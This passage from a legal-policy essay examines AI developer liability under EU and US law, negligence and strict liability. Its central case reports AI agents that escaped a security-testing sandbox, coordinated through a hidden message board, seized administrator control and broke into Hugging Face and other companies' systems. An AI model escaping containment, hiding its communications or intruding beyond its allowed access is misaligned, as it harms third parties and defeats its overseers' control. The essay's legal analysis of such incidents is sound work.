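The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". The 1985 rules still govern products that reached the market earlier.

Frequent updates complicate this division. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a substantial modification after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Where product-safety law does not set its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. Replacing a chatbot's model with a much more capable one might qualify, even if the developer kept the same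 name, but a small correction to the chatbot's instructions probably would not.

Member states also have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by about August 2026. Another twelve had prepared drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken early steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Delay matters to victims because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. They need a national law that implements it, or a court willing to interpret existing law in line with it.

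Britain may follow. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let people ask a court for evidence about a high-risk AI system even before they sued. Under certain conditions, the court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault and show that the output caused the damage. Because the proposal built on national fault law, it could have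 helped people and companies whose losses the product directive leaves out, such as victims of discrimination.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) connects this to European worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. Jozef Síkela, a European commissioner, instead said that member states and members of the European Parliament could not agree, according to 72news.ru's *В Европарламенте поссорились из-за правил ответственности для создателей ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of Politico's reporting. Both explanations may be right, since a stalled proposal is easy to drop when the aim is to simplify the law. Fault claims over AI now depend on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

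The attack on Hugging Face renewed interest in the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI.

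The product directive would do little about such an attack. Hugging Face could not claim under it because it is a company. A developer also escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service includes its first commercial use in the EU, so a developer that uses an unreleased model at a European office might be liable. Running a test in the United States would probably not count as putting the model into service, even if the harm occurs in Europe.

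Opponents of a new law say the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, is enough. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, took this view in the debate, and so has Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and fine them. Fines may discourage dangerous experiments, but they do not compensate the victims. Uuk also described lawmakers' concern that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when developers' experiments cause harm.

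### What an American claimant would still have to prove

American proposals differ widely in what a claimant like the woman in Vilnius would have to prove. Some bills use the language of product liability but would still require her to prove negligence, and calling the model a product gives her little help with that. Under the Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502*, a developer is liable only if the claimant shows that it failed to exercise reasonable care.

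The main federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would let individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general sue in federal court over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express warranty, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous or defective, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

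The bill's text on congress.wiki closely follows section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)* for ordinary design claims, so the claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design and causation. The woman would have to identify a better way to train or safeguard the chatbot, which the European directive does not require. The bill also offers other routes. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a second basis for a design claim, and Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that a claimant could use circumstantial evidence to support an inference of a defect, much as under the malfunction doctrine.

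This caution is less surprising given the bill's origins, which Leake & Andersson trace partly to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an organisation of conservative state legislators and businesses. The bill would still help claimants by voiding contract terms that waive their rights and by letting them recover from a deployer if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It would override only conflicting state law, so states could give people stronger protection. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists two further sponsors who joined in March 2026 but no roll-call vote.

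The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026, covers only frontier models. It would make the model a product and its developer the manufacturer, and would treat harmful outputs as the product of the model even if nobody foresaw them. This would largely avoid Conway's distinction between the app and the words it produces, though a developer could still raise a free-speech defence. The claimant would have to prove a defect under the state's existing rules, so she would probably still need a reasonable alternative design in a state that requires one.

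The bill adds factors for the court to consider, including whether people could realistically stop the model and whether the developer's tests were reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. The developer would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could infer that they would have hurt its case. These provisions bear directly on the testing gap, but they also mix judging the product with judging the company. A skipped test is better evidence that the developer was careless, or that it could have found and fixed the problem, than that the model is dangerous, because an identical model that passed the test would be just as dangerous.

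New Jersey's A5607 would require a claimant to prove the least. Under current state law, a claimant must prove a defect, and the maker can often defend a design by showing that no practical and feasible alternative existed. The bill, as the National Law Review describes it, would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury a user suffers from using the chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care. The bill does not state whether a claimant must still prove a defect or whether the existing defences survive. On a literal reading, a claimant would need to prove only that using the chatbot injured her. The bill might not help Suzanne Adams's family, because it protects users and she was not one. A committee approved it on 19 October 2026, but neither house had passed it by then.

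California has already enacted a narrower change. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The statute rules out an argument that could have become important as AI agents act with less supervision, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from blaming Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also bar the defence that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

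### Cost and vagueness

Companies object that these rules will be expensive. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* advises Irish businesses that they may have to spend more on risk assessment, safety testing and data protection. Supporters see more testing as a large part of the purpose. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin argued that the threat of lawsuits would make developers design for safety. The Future of Life Institute adds that developers currently use contracts to pass liability to deployers, who are less able to test the model or prevent harm. Its bill would void contracts that require deployers to cover a developer's liability.

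The reply is strongest for costs that prevent harm, such as better tests of how a chatbot responds to someone with an eating disorder. It is less convincing for the cost of defending against weak claims, which the presumptions could increase. It also does little to justify liability for past conduct, because a developer cannot go back and test an old model more carefully. The AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law even if the harm came earlier, which Mondaq says raises concerns about due process and fairness. Nobody yet knows how large these costs will be. The European Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030, including its costs and benefits and whether companies can get product liability insurance.

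The objection about vagueness applies most clearly to A5607. Its definition of a provider could include a shop with a customer-service chatbot, and committee members noted that its geographic reach was unclear. The legislature could fix much of this by stating who is liable and whether a claimant must prove a defect. The European directive's phrase "excessive difficulties" is also vague. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions, although the directive is supposed to prevent such differences. Mondaq's commentary warns that the presumptions might significantly erode the rule that claimants must prove their case. Supporters can answer that the developer holds most of the evidence and may rebut every presumption, but rebuttal is practical only if the developer's tests and records can show what the model would have done.

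Better drafting cannot fully settle how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a frontier model. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, and everyone agrees that chargers should not explode. People do not share a similar expectation about how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice in a long conversation, or how well it must resist a determined user. American courts have long applied similarly open standards to cars and machines, so vagueness alone is a weak reason to reject these laws. But the first developers and victims to go to court will have little idea how much safety the judge will require.

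## The view that negligence should govern AI developers

The European directive and most of the American bills concern models that someone has put on the market or into service. Ramakrishnan thinks this leaves out too much of what frontier developers do. He would make ordinary negligence the basis of their liability, with product liability as a supplement at most. Most scholars of AI and tort law have assumed instead that negligence suits AI badly and that courts should replace much of it with something stricter. But Ramakrishnan is open to a strict rule for the most egregious behaviour of models on sale. He also thinks courts would have to repair negligence law in two places, and he doubts that any form of liability is enough without regulation before release.

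### Harm without a sale

Product liability applies only to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, giving a product away to promote other business also counts. But Ramakrishnan describes several ways a developer could do serious harm without any commercial distribution.

Suppose a developer guards a model's weights poorly, and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people. The victims have no product liability claim, because the developer never sold or distributed the model, but they may well have a negligence claim. Courts sometimes refuse to hold a company responsible for what a criminal did, but they often allow such claims when the danger was severe and the theft foreseeable. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court recognised that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing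 it and using it to kill.

The same reasoning applies if a foreign adversary intercepts weights on their way to government testers. Such deliveries already happen for other purposes. OpenAI's staff, for example, took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. The reasoning also applies if a developer considers a model too dangerous to release but lends it to an outside tester that employs a thief, and a proper check would have revealed this.

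Whether an open release counts as a commercial distribution depends on the developer's motive. It arguably does if a company gives away a model's weights to increase demand for its other products. It almost certainly does not if the developer has no such motive, even if the model is just as dangerous.

Many people in the industry expect some of the worst dangers to come from internal deployment. Ramakrishnan gives a fairly mundane example in which a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on public message boards. The model confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother cannot bring a product liability claim, although he might have had one if the developer had sold access to the same model.

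Courts could define distribution more broadly, as some did when they applied product liability to companies that lease goods. Ramakrishnan replies that those companies were still part of a commercial chain. He also points out that distributors can be liable as well as makers, so if a free, non-commercial release counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built the model into a free app could be liable too. A court could exempt the hobbyist, but each exemption would make the law less predictable. This is a good reason for judges to be cautious, but a weaker objection to a statute, which could explicitly cover internal deployment and exclude hobbyists.

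He also worries that product liability, which developed to protect consumers, can lead courts to overlook people who never bought or used the product. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim over fertiliser that a third party had made into a weapon, because the plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A developer deciding whether to limit an open model's knowledge of biology faces a similar conflict between researchers who want to use the model and people who could die in a pandemic. Under negligence law, the developer owes both groups a duty of care.

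The argument about scope shows that product liability cannot be the only rule, but not that people injured by a publicly available chatbot should have to rely on negligence. Most pending private lawsuits involve such chatbots. How much the gaps in product liability matter depends on how often developers hurt outsiders without selling anything.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. OpenAI explained in a technical report the following month that the containment had failed. From 8 July, agents (copies of a model that use software tools to carry out a task) reached the internet and began looking for material related to their test.

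Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 workers in its dataset service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other services. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers commercially, but the main actor was a research prototype that only a few employees used and OpenAI never intended to release.

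Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a separate 91-page analysis by two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, of how the agents worked together through a secret message board. OpenAI first disclosed the board in a presentation on 5 August. According to OpenAI's own report, on 20 July its staff disabled 311 internal repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

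OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal server, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to a test whose agents were using the same server to get further into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and put fixes in place. The security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day through a different, previously unknown flaw.

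OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It traced the break-in to its own models only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Anthropic soon made a similar disclosure. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

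### What Hugging Face would have to prove

A product liability claim would probably fail early because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model that did most of the work. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies involved ran inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards, so Hugging Face's claim would not concern anything a customer had received. The doctrine would better fit a claim against the supplier of the flawed server software, because that supplier had distributed the software.

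Hugging Face might instead seek strict liability by arguing that running agents with strong hacking abilities is an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care would reduce it, how valuable the activity is, and whether it is common. Few companies test frontier models for hacking ability, which helps Hugging Face. It also helps that OpenAI still had the models, since courts usually refuse to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. But better containment would have removed much of the risk, the tests have real value, and courts rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous.

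Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against hacking, requires proof of intent, and that no court has decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without a human directing it. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence.

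Negligence does not require intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that it fits the facts better. It emphasises that OpenAI deliberately disabled safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous activity, and ran the models in an environment that could not contain them. Disabling the classifiers was not obviously careless, because a test with every safeguard on cannot show what a model can do. Hugging Face would have a stronger argument that OpenAI was careless to resume testing on 7 July. In Learned Hand's terms, the burden of waiting was some lost research time, while the events of May and June had shown that another escape was highly probable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

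OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the flaws it knew about and could not have foreseen a new one. But a plaintiff generally has to show only that this kind of accident was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. After the break-in, OpenAI blocked the test entirely and at first cut off all outbound network access for its research workloads. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use such later precautions to prove earlier carelessness, though she can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

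Causation also seems provable. If OpenAI had kept the tests suspended, those agents would not have been running. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer causation when the defendant's carelessness raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened. OpenAI might still argue for lower damages, because the agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that its users had left exposed.

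The hardest part of the claim would be the kind of loss. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a computer worm that escapes from a developer's test environment and damages property on millions of machines, and thought the developer could plausibly be liable in negligence. But Hugging Face's most obvious losses are the costs of investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and securing its systems, and negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan himself describes a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database, destroys nothing, and forces the company to spend heavily on protecting itself. He concludes that tort law currently gives the company no remedy, citing the California Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003).

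Hugging Face could argue that altering its systems counts as property damage. If that argument failed, it could not recover its loss in negligence, even if OpenAI had been careless. A strict liability claim might well fail for the same reason. Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness under strict liability, but OpenAI's own report already supplies much of the evidence on that point.

### Losses that negligence leaves out

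Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a remedial black hole. The standard case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money by relying on an audit that accountants had carelessly prepared. New York's highest court refused to let the lender recover in negligence because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Under the same rule, a developer that carelessly produces a model that defrauds people owes no duty to those who lose money by relying on what the model tells them.

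Courts similarly allow negligence claims for emotional distress only in a few situations, such as when the plaintiff was in physical danger or saw a close relative killed. If a chatbot had sexual conversations with a child, causing severe distress but no physical injury, the child's case would fit none of these situations.

Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. A developer would be liable only if it had been careless. He does not want a general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss. Under that duty, users might sue when a developer retires a chatbot they have grown attached to, as some people did to GPT-4o, and a programming teacher might be liable when a former student commits online fraud.

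Ramakrishnan's best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee defrauded outsiders, and New York's highest court let a negligent supervision claim proceed even though the loss was purely financial. The bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A developer is even more closely connected to an agent than an employer is to an employee, because it made the agent. Ramakrishnan also relies on developers' promises to governments to guard against such behaviour. These are a weaker basis for a duty to victims, most of whom have never heard of them, though he argues that governments obtained them partly on the public's behalf.

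For a case like Hugging Face's, Ramakrishnan would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to define the developer's duty. The court would ask whether the agents' conduct would have broken the statute if humans had done it, and then whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to prevent it. The court would not need to find that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. He thinks an agent that pursues goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. The agents need not have meant any harm. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but a person who breaks in only to look for exam answers still commits burglary.

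His usual wording concerns agents that a developer releases, but OpenAI lost control of a model it had not released, so a court would need to extend his rule by what seems a small step. The whole proposal may be less modest than he claims. He would consider similar duties for models that expose private information or make unauthorised contract offers, and he accepts that each duty would need its own justification. Judges in fifty states could take a long time to work these out.

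### Proving carelessness

The other weakness Ramakrishnan admits is that breach is hard to prove. He does not expect many victims of egregious behaviour to lose for this reason, because they can usually find evidence in the developer's documents. But obtaining and explaining those documents is expensive, so some victims will settle for less or never sue. They may also struggle to find expert witnesses. Much of the expertise is inside the frontier companies, and many outside specialists used to work there, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

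Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine for negligence. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for her but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. He suggests several definitions of a malfunction: conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, a breach of clear public expectations about safety, or behaviour contrary to the developer's own specific intentions.

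In cases involving unreleased models, this would provide the kind of help that the product liability version gives buyers. It also matches how people reason about machines. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Anat Lior says that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data.

The inference of carelessness is less secure for a frontier model, because care may not eliminate the behaviour. Suppose a very careful developer reduces the rate at which its chatbot encourages suicide to one in ten million conversations. The chatbot will still do it about a hundred times in a billion conversations. If juries infer carelessness each time, the developer is close to being strictly liable. Ramakrishnan regards this as an advantage, because victims would get most of the benefit of strict liability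 while the developer could still show how careful it had been. How much this would help the developer depends on whether jurors accept that a carefully made model can give a dreadful answer.

### When outsiders do the testing

Some of the specialists whom a plaintiff might call as witnesses also test models for developers, so they could become defendants. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it would have trouble blaming an evaluator. If an outside firm runs the test, both the firm and the developer may be at fault. The developer usually knows more about what the model can do, while the firm may control the network and the computers the model runs on.

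Ramakrishnan thinks a commercial testing firm should be liable alongside the developer if it fails badly enough, for instance by grossly neglecting to check whether a model commits fraud. He would consider holding such firms liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and he suggests that non-profit safety testers should perhaps be immune altogether. Immunity would keep small organisations from abandoning safety work for fear of one lawsuit, and many of them could not pay large damages anyway.

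That reasoning is stronger for a tester that misses a danger than for one that creates one. If a tester overlooks a model's tendency to commit fraud, the developer still decides whether to release the model. But a tester that mistakenly connects a hacking agent to the open internet exposes strangers to a risk they would not otherwise have faced. The victims would then have to show that the developer was careless too, perhaps because it had not checked the tester's security or explained what the model could do.

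Outside researchers may also see only part of an incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune. That period includes the attack but not the alarm on 27 June or the discovery on 5 July, the two events that matter most to whether OpenAI was careless. OpenAI's own report covers both, but a plaintiff would want the internal messages about them. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about the incident, Axios reports.

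### A professional standard of care

Some scholars would keep negligence but hold developers to a professional standard of care. Ramakrishnan cites Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) and Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) as suggesting such a standard, modelled on the liability of doctors. Choi also criticises product liability because courts may treat an AI system as a separate object and give too little attention to the people and processes behind it. Ramakrishnan shares that concern, though he relies on the ordinary duty of reasonable care.

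The choice of standard affects how much weight a court gives to common practice. In an ordinary negligence case, a company's failure to follow its industry's safety practices is strong evidence against it, but a company that followed them can still lose. In medical malpractice, courts have traditionally let the profession's customs largely define the standard of care, so a doctor who did what competent colleagues do has usually met it, even if a jury would have preferred something safer.

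Deferring to professional custom works best when a profession has had time to learn which practices are safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that best practices for frontier AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse, were only emerging. Two years later, both OpenAI and Anthropic had let models reach other companies' systems during security tests. If other developers contained their agents in much the same way, OpenAI could cite the breaches at Anthropic as evidence that it had followed custom. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could still decide that the whole industry had been careless.

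The comparison with doctors is also awkward because a patient can usually identify the doctor who treated her, whereas many teams contribute to a frontier model. Executives may also overrule the engineers, as the Raine family alleges happened at OpenAI. A standard for individual engineers would not cover such a decision unless it also bound the company.

A professional standard would probably make the shortage of experts worse, since the plaintiff would need someone to testify about what competent developers do, and the people who know best work for the defendant or its competitors. California requires large developers to publish their procedures for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, so without such a witness she could at least compare a developer's conduct with its own procedures.

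Ramakrishnan suggests a statutory rule that would not depend on a settled custom. A legislature could impose penalties or extra damages on a developer, and make its directors personally liable, if the developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Because one developer's precaution would be enough to set the standard, developers might have a reason to keep their best precautions secret or to avoid being the first to adopt them.

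## The view that catastrophic harm needs strict liability

Under Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer that takes reasonable care usually owes its victims nothing, even after a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of a much longer law-review article, he explains that courts do not treat declining to build the model as a reasonable precaution, so a victim suing for negligence must identify another step that would have prevented the harm. He adds that much of the expected harm comes from disasters so large that no company could pay the damages, or no working court would be left to hear the case.

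Weil would use strict liability to address the problem of proof, and a new kind of punitive damages to address harm that nobody could pay for. He also wants developers to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, he was presenting liability as the central pillar of AI governance, according to Harvard Law School's notice for his talk there, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

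### An abnormally dangerous activity

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that if an AI system has properties that nobody can predict or control, courts should regard both its training and its deployment as abnormally dangerous activities. In his examples of such activities, someone whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, or whose dynamite throws rubble onto a passer-by, has to pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil accepts that including AI would significantly extend the doctrine, but thinks it fits the reasons behind it.

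Moving from negligence to strict liability matters most for the danger that remains after a developer has done everything reasonable. Suppose careful engineers still leave a small chance that a model will bring down a power grid. Under negligence, the developer would not have to pay for the damage, so it has no financial reason to reduce that chance by training a weaker model or waiting another year. Under strict liability, it would have to pay, and would weigh that cost when deciding whether to train the model at all.

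Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face shows why strict liability should apply. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks advanced models create a risk to digital infrastructure that guardrails can reduce but never remove. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care requires in such a fast-changing field.

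The break-in is an awkward example, however, because better containment might have prevented it. It looks more like the result of carelessness than of a danger that care can't remove. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally tied the doctrine to physical harm, so they would have to extend it further to cover stolen data or lost money.

### A bill for the largest disasters

A legislature could settle the classification by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states from July 2026, would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. Victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Because the bill includes training, it would also cover harm from a model the developer never sold.

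The bill applies to anyone who has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The model must be able to perform at least two kinds of cognitive task, such as language and planning, and to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who manages the developer's training or release decisions day to day also counts as a developer, but a passive investor does not. Deployers, cloud companies, users and universities are exempt from this form of liability, though they remain liable under existing law.

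A harm is catastrophic if a model causes any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A hundred suicides in a year could count as a catastrophe if the families proved that one company's chatbot had caused them. If 99 people died, each family would also have to prove carelessness or a defect, but with one more death none of them would. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not count as a catastrophe.

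Like the Institute's product liability bill, this bill bars the defence that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design, and it voids contracts that make another company cover the developer's liability. It also bars the defence that the model acted autonomously or had intelligence, understanding or intent of its own. Careful testing would not be a defence, because liability would not depend on fault. The developer could not rely on contract terms that send victims to arbitration or limit its liability, but it could still argue that its model did not cause the harm.

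Several frontier developers may have contributed to one model, for example if one company trained it and another fine-tuned it. Victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed.

Under the bill, a developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or derived model. The bill's general rule has no time limit and does not require foreseeability, and the text leaves unclear how the two rules fit together. On one reading, a developer that gave up control of its weights would face less liability than one that kept control. That would be hard to defend, since only the developer that kept control can repair the model.

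*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues mainly that victims can't prove their claims because the evidence about design and safety is inside a few companies. The bill would largely solve that problem, but victims would still need a defendant that could pay, and the bill doesn't require insurance or include special punitive damages. Making several developers liable increases the money available, but Weil, answering a reader of his summary, estimated that it would increase what victims could recover by less than tenfold.

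### Harm larger than the developer

A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof. It can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs twice its value or fifty times. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for the responsible company to pay for.

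Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

$5 trillion × 1/10,000 = $500 million

A developer worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. Society should want the developer to take a $200 million precaution that would remove the risk, but doing so would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $10 million.

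Weil's solution is to charge the developer for the missing $490 million in a case it can afford. Suppose the same flaw has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident, in which an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital network. If the court adds punitive damages of $10 billion to the hospitals' compensation, the developer's expected cost rises by $500 million, which is 5% of $10 billion. This slightly overshoots, because the developer already faces $10 million of the risk. The exact award would be

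(1/10,000 × $4.9 trillion) ÷ 0.05 = $9.8 billion

The developer would be paying for a catastrophe that had not happened, which may seem unfair. The award is meant to make the developer take the risk into account beforehand, because it could not pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

This works only if preventing the smaller accident also reduces the risk of the larger one. Otherwise a developer could fix whatever shuts down hospital networks and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precaution against the accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Suppose that precaution would halve the chance of the accident but cut the chance of the catastrophe by only a tenth. It would avoid about $49 million in uncompensated expected harm, and an award of just under $2 billion would give the developer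 a financial incentive of the same size to adopt it.

The scheme also depends on smaller accidents being reasonably likely. If the hospital accident had a 0.1% chance instead of 5%, the award would have to be $490 billion, nearly five times what the developer owns. Weil accepts that his framework would not work well if warning accidents were rare, or if company leaders expected them to be.

### Whether a court could make the award

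American courts could not award such damages under current law. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges that this rules them out for ordinary carelessness, let alone for harm without fault. He also finds no precedent for calculating them from harm that never happened. Courts cannot change these rules for AI alone, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route.

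Even with a statute, courts would have to estimate the probabilities, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects their estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. In the example, the award rises to $98 billion if the court puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and falls to $98 million if it chooses 1 in a million. Expert witnesses could defend any of these figures, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Trout also doubts that the threat of such awards would improve safety much, because developers might find good lawyers a better investment. A developer that studied its own catastrophic risks would be giving plaintiffs numbers they could use to seek a larger award.

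When courts estimate uncertain quantities, such as what an injured child would have earned in a lifetime, they can draw on data about wages and life expectancy. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Weil's best reply would be that leaving the risk out amounts to estimating it at zero. A legislature could make awards more consistent by having a public body set the probabilities for every case.

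The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards much beyond a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy the Due Process Clause. If the hospital accident causes $200 million in losses, a punitive award of $9.8 billion would be 49 times the losses. At a ratio of nine to one, the court could award $1.8 billion, which would add $90 million to the developer's expected cost and close less than a fifth of the gap.

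In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Nearly all the victims of the imagined catastrophe would be such people. Weil could reply that nobody has injured them yet and that the award is not really a punishment. He could also cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. The lead opinion relied partly on the much greater harm the defendant's scheme could have caused had it succeeded. But that harm was in the millions of dollars and followed directly from what the defendant was trying to do, unlike a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. Courts would probably not uphold an award of nearly $10 billion for a $200 million accident.

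### Charging for the risk in advance

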